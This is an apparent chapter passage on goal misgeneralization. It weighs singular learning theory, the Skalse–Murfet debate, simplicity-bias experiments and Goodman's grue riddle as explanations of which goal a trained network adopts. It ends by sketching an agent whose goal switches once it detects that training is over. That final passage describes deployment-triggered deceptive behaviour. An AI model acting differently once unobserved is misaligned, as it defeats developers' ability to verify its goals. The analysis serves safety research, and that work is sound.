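Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make a further claim that does not require the two solutions to tie. They imagine a set of training data that specifies the intended behavior perfectly, so that this behavior alone has the lowest loss. A simpler, unintended solution comes close to it. Let $\delta$ be the difference in loss per sample and $\Delta\lambda$ the difference in coefficients. The crossing follows as in the earlier example with a gap of 0.001 nats: if the lower-order terms of the two free energies cancel, the posterior prefers the simpler solution as long as

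$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\delta}.$$

With $\Delta\lambda = 10$ and a loss gap of one millionth of a nat, the right-hand side is ten million, and the posterior puts more weight on the higher-loss solution until there are about 190 million samples.

Suppose that one training level in a million in the supervised version of CoinRun has its coin away from the end. If an end-seeking network loses one nat on each of these levels and otherwise does as well as a coin-seeking one, the gap is one millionth. If the end-seeking network is also simpler by ten units of $\lambda$, the posterior switches to the coin-seeking network only after about 190 levels with a moved coin. Each of those levels is clear evidence about the right goal, but the total evidence must reach $10 \log n$ nats to outweigh the difference in complexity.

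The constants matter less here than in an exact tie. If they differed by a factor of a thousand, the crossing would move by only about 7 million samples. An error in the assumed $\Delta\lambda$ of 10 would matter much more, since the crossing point moves roughly in proportion to $\Delta\lambda$.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to AI systems whose developers train them on a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications. A shortcut that fits these documents on most training inputs could use fewer effective parameters than the intended behavior, so training might find the shortcut first and perhaps stay with it. They add that pruning and quantization, which shrink a trained network to run on small devices, tend to trade performance for lower complexity and could make the problem worse.

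Applying this Bayesian result to real training relies on the hypothesis that the solutions gradient descent tends to find change over training steps much as the posterior changes with more samples.

### Two ways to learn from examples

The main evidence they cite for that hypothesis comes from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, with two layers and 2.65 million parameters. Each training sequence had sixteen pairs $(x, y)$, where $y$ was a fixed linear function of the eight-dimensional $x$ plus noise. The network had to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the pairs before it. The function's weight vector, which the researchers call the task, came from a fixed list of $M$ tasks.

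One good method is ridge regression, which estimates the task from the pairs seen so far and works for any task. The other takes a weighted average of the $M$ listed tasks, with more weight on those that fit the pairs. It predicts better in training for any finite $M$ because it uses the list, but it does worse on tasks that aren't listed.

Which method the fully trained networks approximated depended on the length of the list. With up to 128 tasks they ended near the list method, and with 362 or more they ended near ridge regression. With between 16 and 128 tasks, the networks first moved towards ridge regression, and their loss on new tasks fell. They later moved towards the list method, and their loss on new tasks rose again. One would expect this order if ridge regression had a higher training loss but a lower LLC.

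Carroll and colleagues then checked the LLCs, but they could not measure the coefficient of an ideal method because the LLC depends on the architecture. Instead, they used fully trained networks, with those trained on few tasks standing in for the list method and those trained on very many standing in for ridge regression. The estimates for the list method rose with the number of tasks and passed the estimate for ridge regression at around the point where the detour began. Above 32 tasks, however, the list-method estimates leveled off, which was unexpected because a longer list should take more parameters to store. The researchers suggest that these networks may have approximated the method incompletely.

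The theory also predicts that ridge regression should always be replaced eventually, because its training loss is higher for any finite list of tasks, but with 362 or more tasks this never happened. Carroll and colleagues do not settle why, but suggest limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

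So the LLC tracked which of two algorithms a network used, and with it the network's performance on new tasks. But the two algorithms differ in training loss, so the loss alone would have been enough to tell them apart. The new tasks are also, strictly speaking, inside the support of the training distribution, because Gaussian noise can take any value and so gives every possible sequence some tiny probability. The experiment is therefore good evidence for a tradeoff between loss and complexity, but it does not test the case of two goals that tie. Carroll and colleagues note that the tradeoff does not explain grokking, where the simpler solution comes second and has equal loss, although they think lower-order terms in the free energy could.

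### The mouse and the corner

An experiment in reinforcement learning comes closer to linking the learning coefficient to off-distribution behavior. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) first had to extend Watanabe's theorems to reinforcement learning. It replaces the loss with regret, which is the best achievable expected reward minus the expected reward of the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). To evaluate one policy using episodes produced by another, it weights each episode by its probability under the first policy divided by its probability under the second.

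With these changes, the free energy again includes the terms $n$ times the regret and $\lambda \log n$. The theorem requires that an optimal policy almost always receives the optimal reward, which is true if actions have predictable effects. Like Watanabe's theorems, it also requires analyticity, so it does not strictly cover the ReLU network in the experiment.

The agent is a mouse on an 11-by-11 grid that receives a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, discounted by the number of steps it takes. In the setting that the first version of the paper analyzes most closely, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 32% of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The mouse typically went through three phases during training. First it moved up or left at random. Then it took a shortest route to the corner, choosing one that passed through the cheese if there was one. Finally it went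 straight to the cheese wherever it was.

Elliott and colleagues estimated LLCs for 23 agents in each phase, once using the training mix of levels and once using only levels with the cheese in the corner. The table gives the averages, with the spread between estimates in brackets. (The paper calls the spread a sample variance, but the symbol it uses suggests a standard deviation.)

| Phase | LLC, training mix | LLC, cheese in the corner |
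|---|---|---|
| 1: up or left at random | 31 (3) | 45 (6) |
| 2: to the corner | 107 (16) | 103 (34) |
| 3: to the cheese | 562 (40) | 246 (149) |

The last column is the most important. Levels with the cheese in the corner are like the original CoinRun levels, and the other levels are like those with a moved coin. When the cheese is in the corner, going to the corner and going to the cheese are both optimal, so both have zero regret. The average LLC still more than doubles from phase 2 to phase 3, as one would expect from the view of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues. The abstract of the first version presented this as a sign that the LLC reflects changes in the underlying algorithm and not only in performance.

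The direction of the difference also fits training results. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, agents trained only on levels with the cheese in the corner learned to go to the corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. A lower LLC for the corner-seeking policy on those levels would favor this outcome.

This result calls for caution. In phase 3 the spread between estimates is larger than the difference between the two averages, so a single agent's estimate is a poor guide to its phase. A revised version of the paper no longer makes the claim in its abstract or conclusion. Instead, an appendix describes the transition as "frequently visible" in estimates from corner levels, as a spike or a sudden change of slope, and notes that these estimates vary much more than those from the training mix.

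The agents also trained on levels with cheese all over the grid. A network trained only on corner levels might implement the same cheese-seeking policy with different weights, and its LLC could be different. So the comparison shows that two policies that perform equally well on some levels can have different LLCs on those levels, but it doesn't show what the LLCs would have been if the agents had trained only on those levels.

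The estimates may also be far from the exact coefficients. The revised version used 25 training runs with slightly different settings and gives average estimates of about 28, 126 and 329 for the three phases. Its sampler multiplies the average excess regret by 1,000 to get the LLC, so an estimate of 329 means that the mouse's reward fell by about 0.33 on average as the sampler changed the policy's weights, when the reward for an episode is at most 1. This is far from the limit of zero excess regret in which the exponent is defined, so the estimate probably reflects how robust the policy is to fairly large changes in its weights.

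Elliott and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation of the main pattern, that the LLC is just the regret on another scale. If it were, the averages for the three phases would lie on a straight line, but a statistical test over 23 runs rejected this ($p$ about 0.0001). The overall size of the weights doesn't explain the pattern either, because it grew steadily through training, not in steps.

### From a number to a goal

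Even if the LLC differs between two networks that behave identically in training, one still has to work out which goal corresponds to which value. In the three-weight example, the networks with $a = 1$ and $a = -1$ respond to $x_3$ in opposite ways, yet both have an LLC of 1. A designer also couldn't determine from the LLC whether the network should respond to $x_3$. If $x_3$ were a fire alarm, the solution with higher posterior probability would be the dangerous one, because it does not respond to the alarm.

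The solution with the lower LLC can have either the better or the worse goal. In the regression experiment it also worked on new tasks, but in the mouse experiment it ran to the corner and missed the cheese. In both studies, the researchers identified the networks' behaviors by testing them on other inputs, and matched the coefficients to those behaviors afterwards. Inferring a new agent's goal from its LLC would require reference values from a coin-seeking and an end-seeking network of the same architecture, and anyone who had those two networks could test the new agent directly by moving the coin.

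The coefficient can also change while the goal stays the same. In the mouse experiment, the LLC estimate fell gradually in the later part of phases 2 and 3, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. They could compute the policy for all 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so a hidden difference in behavior on the grid can't explain the fall.

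Comparing LLCs between architectures can rank models in the wrong order. In a footnote, without giving the data, Lakkapragada mentions a test in which two models were fitted to sine waves. A wide ReLU network memorized its training points, while a linear model built from sine and cosine functions generalized. The ReLU network had the lower LLC because it had so many redundant parameters.

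## The view that the architecture decides

The mismatch in Lakkapragada's sine-wave test is an example of a general problem. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who has also worked on why neural networks generalize, raised it earlier in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Skalse argues that a low learning coefficient does not guarantee a simple function or good generalization, because SLT leaves out what determines which functions a learner favors.

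For a Bayesian learner, those preferences come from the prior over parameters and from the parameter-function map, which matches each parameter setting to the function it computes. The architecture fixes this map. Together, the prior and the map give every function a probability before the learner sees any data. If two functions fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, so any preference between them, called the learner's inductive bias, was there from the start.

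Watanabe's theorems allow any prior that is positive near the best settings and any map that meets their technical conditions. They therefore cover learners that generalize badly as well as those that generalize well, and Skalse concludes that they can't explain why neural networks generalize well.

Skalse is concerned with small amounts of data. A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually does well on new digits, whereas one would expect a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points to do very badly. Classical learning theory already explains why both would succeed with unlimited data. Skalse calls SLT's own result on generalization "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand" because it guarantees good performance only relative to the learner's implicit prior. This is a little unfair, since the excess loss of $\lambda/n$ applies to each fixed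 true distribution, however improbable under the prior. But it applies only once $n$ is large, and how large depends on the prior.

### A polynomial with fifteen parameters

Skalse supports the argument with a learner that fits polynomials of degree four using far more parameters than it needs. Going by the discussion under the post, its parameter-function map is

$$f(x) = \theta_1\theta_2\theta_3\theta_4\theta_5 + \theta_6\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\,x + \theta_{10}\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\,x^2 + \theta_{13}\theta_{14}\,x^3 + \theta_{15}\,x^4.$$

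In Skalse's example, the only data point is $x = 1$, $y = 1$. Both the constant function 1 and $x^4$ fit it. Skalse claims that the constant is the better guess but that $x^4$ has the lower learning coefficient, because more directions in parameter space leave the function unchanged there. At $x^4$, fourteen parameters can be zero, and changing any one of them alone does not change the function.

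The claim about the coefficient is wrong for this model. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the excess loss is

$$K = \tfrac12\,\bigl(f(1) - 1\bigr)^2,$$

and $f(1)$ is the sum of the five products. Its derivative with respect to $\theta_{15}$ is 1 everywhere, so $f(1) - 1$ can serve as a coordinate near any exact fit, and $\lambda = 1/2$ at all of them. Skalse counts the directions that leave the whole polynomial unchanged. But with one data point the loss also stays constant when the polynomial changes, provided its value at 1 does not, so there are fourteen flat directions around every fit.

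More data would not produce the difference either. Suppose the inputs take at least five different values, so that only one polynomial fits. $K$ then lies between two multiples of the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient has its own parameters and contributes 1/2 to $\lambda$, so $\lambda = 5/2$ whether the true function is 1 or $x^4$. The multiplicity $m$ is 7 for the constant and 11 for $x^4$, but it affects only the logarithmic factor in the volume.

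Yet Skalse is right that this learner prefers $x^4$, although the learning coefficient does not reflect that preference. If each parameter is drawn uniformly from between −2 and 2, every coefficient lands within 0.01 of those of $x^4$ about 50 times as often as within 0.01 of those of the constant 1. Most of the advantage comes from the constant term, which has to be near zero for $x^4$. That term is a product of five numbers, so it is near zero whenever one of them is small enough, which happens more often than a single parameter being near zero. Both groups of polynomials fit the data point almost equally well, so the posterior odds are also about 50 to one.

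### An example that works

A smaller network gives the kind of case Skalse wanted, with the coefficient itself on the wrong side. Like the silent-switch network in the previous section, it has an input $x_3$ that is always 0 in training, but it now has two outputs:

$$f(x) = (a_1, a_2)\,(b\,x_1 + x_3).$$

The correct outputs are both 0, each with noise of variance 1, and $x_1$ has mean square $s$. Then

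$$K = \tfrac12\, s\,b^2\,(a_1^2 + a_2^2).$$

The network can fit the training data by setting $a_1 = a_2 = 0$, in which case it stays silent on every input. Near such a solution, with $b$ not zero, $K$ behaves like a constant times $a_1^2 + a_2^2$, so the LLC is 1. It can also fit by setting $b = 0$ and leaving $a_1$ and $a_2$ alone. $K$ then behaves like a constant times $b^2$, and the LLC is 1/2. These solutions output $(a_1, a_2)\,x_3$ as soon as $x_3$ appears. (If all three weights are zero, the network is silent and the LLC is 1/2, but this is a single point on the edge of the active solutions.)

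"Always output zero" is the simpler function by almost any ordinary standard, but here it has the higher coefficient. The leading terms of the free energy favor the active solutions by a factor of $\sqrt n$, or a thousand to one at a million samples. With uniform priors on $[-1, 1]$ and $s = 1$, direct integration gives a probability of about 91% that the response to $x_3 = 1$ has length above 1/10, and about 55% that it has length above 1/2. More data hardly changes these figures. In the silent-switch network, the odds were 1,400 to one against a response above 1/2.

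One might object that the task has changed too, since there are now two outputs to get right. A single output is enough, though. Compare these networks:

$$f(x) = a\,(b\,x_1 + x_3) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x) = a\,(b^3 x_1 + x_3).$$

They can compute the same functions. In the first, $K = \tfrac12 s\,a^2b^2$, and silent and active solutions both have an LLC of 1/2. In the second, $K = \tfrac12 s\,a^2b^6$. The silent solutions with $b \neq 0$ have an LLC of 1/2, but the active ones have 1/6, which favors them by a factor of $n^{1/3}$, or a hundred to one at a million samples. Replacing $b$ with $b^3$ is not one of the smooth changes of coordinates that preserve $\lambda$, because its inverse is not smooth at zero. The data and the loss are also the same, so the preference comes only from the map from parameters to functions.

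### The exchange with Murfet

Daniel Murfet, one of the mathematicians developing SLT, replied in the comments under Skalse's post, and the two turned out to disagree less than its title suggested. Murfet distinguished how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all from why neural networks in particular do so in practice. He thinks SLT comes close to answering the first question but does not answer the second, because an answer would need some ingredient specific to neural networks, and the theory had only a few results of that kind. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

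Murfet also agreed that some people had come away believing SLT had settled the second question, and he said Skalse's complaint about how its supporters presented it was fair. Skalse accepted that the theorems are true and nontrivial, and said that a low $\lambda$ "almost certainly is correlated with simplicity" in neural networks. He objects that the theorems do not establish this correlation, so it is an additional assumption.

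They still differ over how much the theory contributes. Murfet holds that $\lambda$ measures how hard it is to refine a solution within a particular model, and he does not accept that it ought to match an intuitive idea of simplicity. Given a parameter setting with excess loss below $1/n$, finding one with excess loss below $1/(n+1)$ means locating a slightly smaller region, which by the volume law takes about $\lambda/n$ nats of information. An architecture could make this refinement easy around a complicated function and hard around a simple one, as in the two examples above.

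He also points to Watanabe's formula for the expected loss of a single setting drawn from the posterior,

$$G(n) \approx L_0 + \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n},$$

where $L_0$ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the fit varies across the posterior. The puzzle about neural networks then becomes why $L_0$, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are small on natural data. Skalse grants that this is progress but expects more from studying the parameter-function map directly. Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam thought the choice less stark. Foré, in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, counts Skalse's alternative as learning theory for singular models too, and suggests investigating how it relates to the learning coefficient.

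Skalse and Murfet also disagree about the limit of infinite data. Skalse thinks results in this limit are of little use for the cases that need explaining. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises the related concern that in a network with very many parameters, the approximation could be off by an exponentially large factor at finite sample sizes. Murfet regards this as an empirical question, and reports that the free energy formula has worked surprisingly well at fairly small $n$ in small models. He worries more than Skalse does about the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

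Several readers argued that the polynomial is too artificial to count against SLT. One of them observed that its flat directions come mostly from rescaling factors within a product, which is possible almost everywhere in its parameter space. Networks have additional flat directions at particular functions. For example, the graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces. If two neighboring pieces line up, the corner between them disappears, and the parameters that set its position can change without changing the function. Graphs with fewer visible corners therefore have more flat directions, so in this case simpler functions are more degenerate. Skalse agreed that this is probably true of neural networks, but said that one could choose a parameterization where it fails.

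The same reader hoped that the loss landscape might contain everything one needs to know about generalization. Skalse first replied that, with unlimited data, the landscape determines the parameter-function map over the data distribution, but then withdrew this claim except for noiseless binary classification with a separate loss for each input in the support. Even that exception does not cover levels with a moved coin, because they lie outside the support.

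### What random networks compute

Skalse proposes a different explanation of generalization, based on two empirical claims. The first is that a network with randomly chosen parameters computes the function $f$ with probability roughly $2^{-K(f)}$, where $K(f)$ is now the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. (The length depends on the programming language.) The second is that gradient descent resembles drawing parameters at random until some setting fits the data. If both are true, training should usually find a simple function that fits.

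The most controlled evidence comes from *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), which studies functions that take seven bits and return one. There are only 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits describes each function completely, and there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, such functions. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general, so the researchers instead used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression of the string.

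In one experiment, researchers drew 100 million random parameter settings for a network with ten layers of 40 tanh units and recorded the function each one produced. When the random weights had a standard deviation of 1 (after the usual scaling), a function of complexity $K$ had a probability roughly proportional to $2^{-K}$. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$, so the network was about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so much more numerous that most random networks computed complex ones.

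Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and picking one uniformly at random does no better than chance. Across 1,000 random starts, the networks with smaller initial weights generalized far better on simple targets than those with larger ones, but both did badly on very complex targets. In a related test with 100 training inputs, all solutions found in 10,000 samples had complexity below about 70 for the small weights and above about 70 for the large weights.

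This experiment is useful because the architecture stayed the same while the bias changed. It is also direct evidence that the learning coefficient leaves out something important. A normal prior is positive everywhere whether its standard deviation is 1 or 8, so every parameter setting has the same $\lambda$ under both. The difference in test error came from the prior, which Watanabe's formulas put in the constant term, and at 64 samples that term is evidently not negligible. However, the experiment complicates the view that the architecture alone decides, because the scale of the weights hardly affected the bias in ReLU networks but mattered a great deal in tanh networks.

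The pattern also appeared with images. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits or on 5,000 small color photos from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and test error rose with larger initial weights and more layers. They couldn't calculate the full Bayesian prediction for networks of this size, so the only evidence here is that the trends agree.

The claim about gradient descent rests mainly on *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, a 2021 comparison by Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis. According to the later paper, the comparison found that the probability that training finds a given function agrees to first order with the function's Bayesian posterior probability, across many datasets and architectures. For the seven-bit functions, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the measured prior over complexities by an estimate of how well functions at each complexity fit the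 data. This product predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that training found. The agreement is only approximate, and the gap that Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko found in binary-weight networks also suggests this.

Gradient descent can also fail to find a simple function. Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss parity as an example in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*. The parity function checks whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. A short program can compute it, but no gradual path of improvement leads to it. Dmitry argues that what training can find matters even more than what the prior favors.

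Another gap in the explanation is that the general theorem behind the $2^{-K}$ law gives only an upper limit on a function's probability. The theorem applies to any simple parameter-function map, including the polynomial learner's, and simple functions can still be extremely improbable under it. A commenter on Skalse's post pointed out that this leaves open the original question of why neural networks give high probability to so many of the simple functions that turn out to be useful. Lucius, writing with colleagues, suggests that for this to happen, the network has to behave somewhat like a general-purpose computer with limited resources, with its parameters as the program. Skalse would like to know the exact complexity measure that each architecture favors, and guesses that for fully connected networks it is close to the size of the smallest logic circuit that computes the function.

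### Inputs missing from training

When a commenter asked Skalse whether he meant performance outside the training distribution by "generalization", he said he mostly meant low test error. The experiments likewise draw the training and test inputs from the same source. But the prior over functions has an advantage over $\lambda$ here, because it covers all 128 inputs, including those not used in training. Two functions that agree on the training inputs and differ elsewhere can have very different prior probabilities, and Bayes' rule applies no matter how the training inputs were chosen.

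The $2^{-K}$ law can also be applied when the seventh bit is always 0 in training and 1 in testing, which again leaves 64 inputs for each. There are $2^{64}$ functions that match the target in training, one for each possible set of test answers. If the target is a simple function that ignores the seventh bit, a typical one of these takes about 68 more bits to describe than the target: about 64 to list its test answers and about 4 to say which value of which bit sets the exceptions apart. If the law holds exactly, such a function is therefore about $2^{68}$ times less probable than the target. But almost all of the $2^{64}$ functions are typical in this sense, so together they have about one sixteenth of the target's probability.

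If the 64 test inputs are instead a random half of the 128, a typical function that fits the training data but is arbitrary on the test inputs differs from the target on about 32 inputs scattered over the whole list. Specifying 32 of 128 inputs takes about 100 bits, and about $2^{61}$ functions are wrong on exactly 32 test inputs, so together these functions have only about one trillionth of the target's probability. Specifying a single exception takes only about 7 bits, so the 64 functions with one error together have about half the target's probability, but each of them still gets 63 of the 64 test inputs right. The same law therefore practically rules out arbitrary behavior on random test inputs, but the odds against it are only about 16 to one when a single bit separates the test inputs from the training inputs. The law is not accurate to within a few bits, and a change of that size in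 the complexity measure could remove even that margin.

This matters because a short description, such as "the coin is not at the end of the level", often separates off-distribution inputs from training inputs. The calculation concerns an idealized prior, and a real network may respond to one changed bit much more smoothly than the law suggests. Mingard and colleagues did not report results for this kind of split, although their setup would make it easy to test.

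The law is even less useful for choosing between simple continuations. When the seventh bit is 1, a network could keep giving the target's answer, give the opposite answer, or always answer 0. The descriptions of these rules differ in length by only a few bits, so the law assigns them similar probabilities. For actual networks those probabilities are only upper limits, so any of the three rules could be much rarer than the law suggests. The same problem arises with "get the coin" and "go to the end". Both are short instructions, and their relative probability depends on how easily a particular network can recognize a coin or the end of a level.

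One could measure that directly in a small network. Mingard and colleagues define a function by its outputs on a chosen list of training and test inputs, which could include levels with a moved coin. One would draw networks at random, keep those that fit the training levels, and count how many go to the coin and how many go to the end of the level when the coin is moved. The count would fully account for the architecture and the prior, but it requires running the networks on the moved-coin levels, so it does not rely on training data alone.

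## The view that finite data cannot settle it: Goodman's riddle

Counting what random networks do on levels with a moved coin goes beyond the training data. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that any prediction about new cases has to draw on something besides past observations, because a finite set of observations fits incompatible predictions equally well. People choose between these predictions only because they already treat some descriptions of the observations as suitable for new cases. Goodman called this the new riddle of induction. If he is right, no amount of training data alone implies anything about what a network will do when the coin moves.

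### Green and grue

Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. The natural conclusion is that all emeralds are green. Now choose a time $t$ in the future. Goodman calls a thing *grue* if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. The emeralds examined so far are also all grue, so they fit "all emeralds are grue" just as well. But for any emerald that nobody examines before $t$, the first generalization implies that it is green and the second that it is blue. The second can be true without any emerald changing color, as long as people examine all the green ones before $t$ and none of the blue ones.

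Examining more emeralds before $t$ does not change the odds between the two generalizations, because both imply that each of these emeralds will be green.

"Grue" sounds like a trick because its definition joins two colors with an "or" and mentions a time. Goodman answers with a second invented word, "bleen". A thing is *bleen* if it is examined before $t$ and is blue, or is not examined before $t$ and is green. The two vocabularies translate into each other as follows.

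| | Examined before $t$ | Not examined before $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Green things | grue | bleen |
| Blue things | bleen | grue |

To someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", it is "green" that sounds like a trick. A thing is green if someone examines it before $t$ and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. The symmetry is exact. Let $c$ be 1 for green and −1 for blue, let $g$ be 1 for grue and −1 for bleen, and let $s$ be 1 for things examined before $t$ and −1 for everything else. Then

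$$g = cs \qquad\text{and}\qquad c = gs.$$

The two formulas are equally long, so a rule based only on the form of the definitions gives no reason to prefer green. Banning any mention of time would not work either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang" refers to a time but can appear in good hypotheses in cosmology.

Predictions that use familiar predicates also fail sometimes. Chemists knew of no reaction involving xenon until 23 March 1962, when Neil Bartlett combined the gas with platinum hexafluoride. Until then, the evidence fitted "inert" and "inert if tested before 23 March 1962 and reactive otherwise" equally well. Bartlett was also using a new reagent, so the surprise came with a change of conditions, as it did with the moved coin.

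### Habit and natural kinds

Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning one may rightly extend them from observed cases to unobserved ones. In a 1947 letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), he admitted he could not define the term, though he could usually tell whether a predicate was projectible.

Goodman's later solution was to choose between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well by preferring the one with better entrenched predicates. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often used it to make predictions. "Green" has a long record of such use and "grue" has none. Goodman held that a category is right because it is entrenched, regardless of how it became entrenched.

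But a community that had always made its predictions with "grue" could defend it in the same way, and its predictions would have been as successful as ours until $t$. The rule also cannot be applied to a freshly initialized network, which has no record of past predictions.

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), the philosopher W. V. Quine connects the riddle to "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds". Any two green emeralds resemble each other in color, but two grue ones may not, since one can be green and the other blue. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine says that people's sense of similarity, to the extent that it leads to successful predictions, is presumably a product of natural selection, and that science later replaces it with more objective standards.

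This may well explain why people expect the next emerald to be green. But that selection all happened before $t$, when ancestors who expected emeralds to be grue would have done equally well, so survival is not evidence for green over grue. Neural networks raise the same problem. Researchers keep the architectures that do well on held-out test data, which selects for a useful sense of similarity on inputs like the training inputs but does not select between "get the coin" and "go to the end".

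Some philosophers reply that the symmetry between the two vocabularies is less of a problem than it seems. Suppose someone translated all of science into grue-like terms, including the descriptions of eyes and measuring instruments. If the symmetry were still perfect, the two sciences would be the same facts in two notations, so there would be no choice to make between them. If it were not perfect, some fact would distinguish green from grue, and an account of induction could use that fact. For example, a camera can register green without containing a clock. This reply is the most useful one for neural networks because it is about mechanisms rather than words.

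### Simplicity depends on a language

Many people's first answer to the riddle is that "all emeralds are green" is simpler. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964, turns this answer into mathematics. It uses a universal computer $U$, which can run any program, and gives each string of bits $x$ the probability that $U$ produces output beginning with $x$ when coin flips decide its program. *Algorithmic Information Theory* writes this as

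$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ and the asterisk allows any continuation. Short programs contribute most, so the probability is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity $K_U(x)$, the length of the shortest program for $x$. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* claims that this prior solves the old problem of how to choose prior probabilities.

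In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) tests the claim on a string of ten zeros. A Python program that prints zeros forever needs only two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes about six. Solomonoff's prior would therefore seem to predict another zero, and by the same reasoning another green emerald. But the lengths depend on which operations the language has built in. Neth contrasts "natural" universal machines with "gruesome" ones, for which the string that switches to ones has the shorter program.

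Defenders of the theory appeal to the invariance theorem. It states that for any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $C$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le C.$$

The proof uses an interpreter, written for $U$, that runs $V$'s programs. Putting this interpreter in front of any program for $V$ gives a program for $U$ with the same output, so $K_U(x)$ exceeds $K_V(x)$ by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and $C$ is the length of the longer interpreter.

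$C$ does not depend on $x$, but nothing limits its size. To see this, take an ordinary machine $U$ and any whole number $k$, and let $x_{\text{grue}}$ be the string that records what "all emeralds are grue" predicts. Now build a machine $V$ that prints $x_{\text{grue}}$ when its program is the single bit 0, and runs $p$ on $U$ when its program is $k$ ones followed by $p$. Any other program produces nothing. $V$ can still do everything $U$ can, so it is universal, but

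$$K_V(x_{\text{grue}}) = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad K_V(x) = K_U(x) + k \ \text{ for every other } x.$$

With $k = 1{,}000$ and prior probabilities proportional to $2^{-K_V}$, grue starts with odds of more than $2^{999}$ to one over green.

Each time a hypothesis correctly predicts a yes-or-no observation with certainty, its odds double relative to guessing by coin flip. After $n$ such observations, its odds have improved by a factor of $2^n$, which is not enough to overcome a handicap of more than $n$ bits. For any finite body of evidence, one can choose a language with a handicap that large. Observations from before $t$ don't favor either green or grue, because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

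The constant becomes negligible relative to the length of the data if we fix two machines first and then collect data without limit. But if we fix the data first and then choose the machines, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything" (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*).

Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher at LMU Munich, also doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's method works. The proof that the method eventually predicts well relies on the prior giving positive weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class. The prior still has that property if one rewrites it as a weighted average of hypotheses, without mentioning program lengths.

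### Agreement in the long run

Another defense is that the choice of language eventually stops mattering. All Solomonoff priors give positive probability to the same events, so a classic theorem in Bayesian statistics implies that any two of them almost surely converge to the same predictions as the data accumulate. Neth accepts this but points out that the theorem does not establish how soon they will agree. A learner might start with 90% of its probability on a switch from green to blue at the millionth emerald and 5% on every emerald being green. After 999,999 green emeralds, it would still be at least 90% confident that the next one will be blue.

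Even with unlimited training data, two learners can still disagree about what a player should do if the coin is moved. More ordinary CoinRun levels can make both certain that the next level will have its coin at the end. But the convergence theorem only concerns the probabilities of events in the sequence they observe, and the coin never moves in that sequence.

Neth's main objection is that no program can compute a Solomonoff prior, so nobody can use one. Real learners would need computable approximations, and for these the theorem can fail. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, such as the one formed by always choosing the next bit that the prior makes less likely. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and shared evidence can then drive them towards maximal disagreement. Supporters of the theory therefore cannot both defend it as a guide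 for real learners and rely on long-run agreement.

Sterkenburg adds that every computable prediction method is an approximation to Solomonoff prediction for some choice of universal machine and computing limits. Calling a trained network such an approximation therefore rules out no behavior. He finds the simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues measured in neural networks interesting in its own right, but sees little sense in treating it as a proxy for a universal standard of simplicity. He thinks researchers should ask which kinds of data this bias suits.

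### Goals with a switch

The same construction works for goals. An agent trained on the original CoinRun levels might have the goal "collect the coin" or the goal "collect the coin until deployment, then go right", where deployment means use after training. Both goals fit every training level perfectly, so more of these levels would not distinguish them.

The second goal looks as contrived as "grue". But an agent that sees only the game screen can't see the date, so it needs some visible sign that training is over to follow this goal. Suppose the sign is a coin that isn't at the end of the level. The agent then goes to the coin in training levels, where the coin is at the end, and to the end in all other levels. It behaves exactly like an agent whose goal is simply "go to the end".

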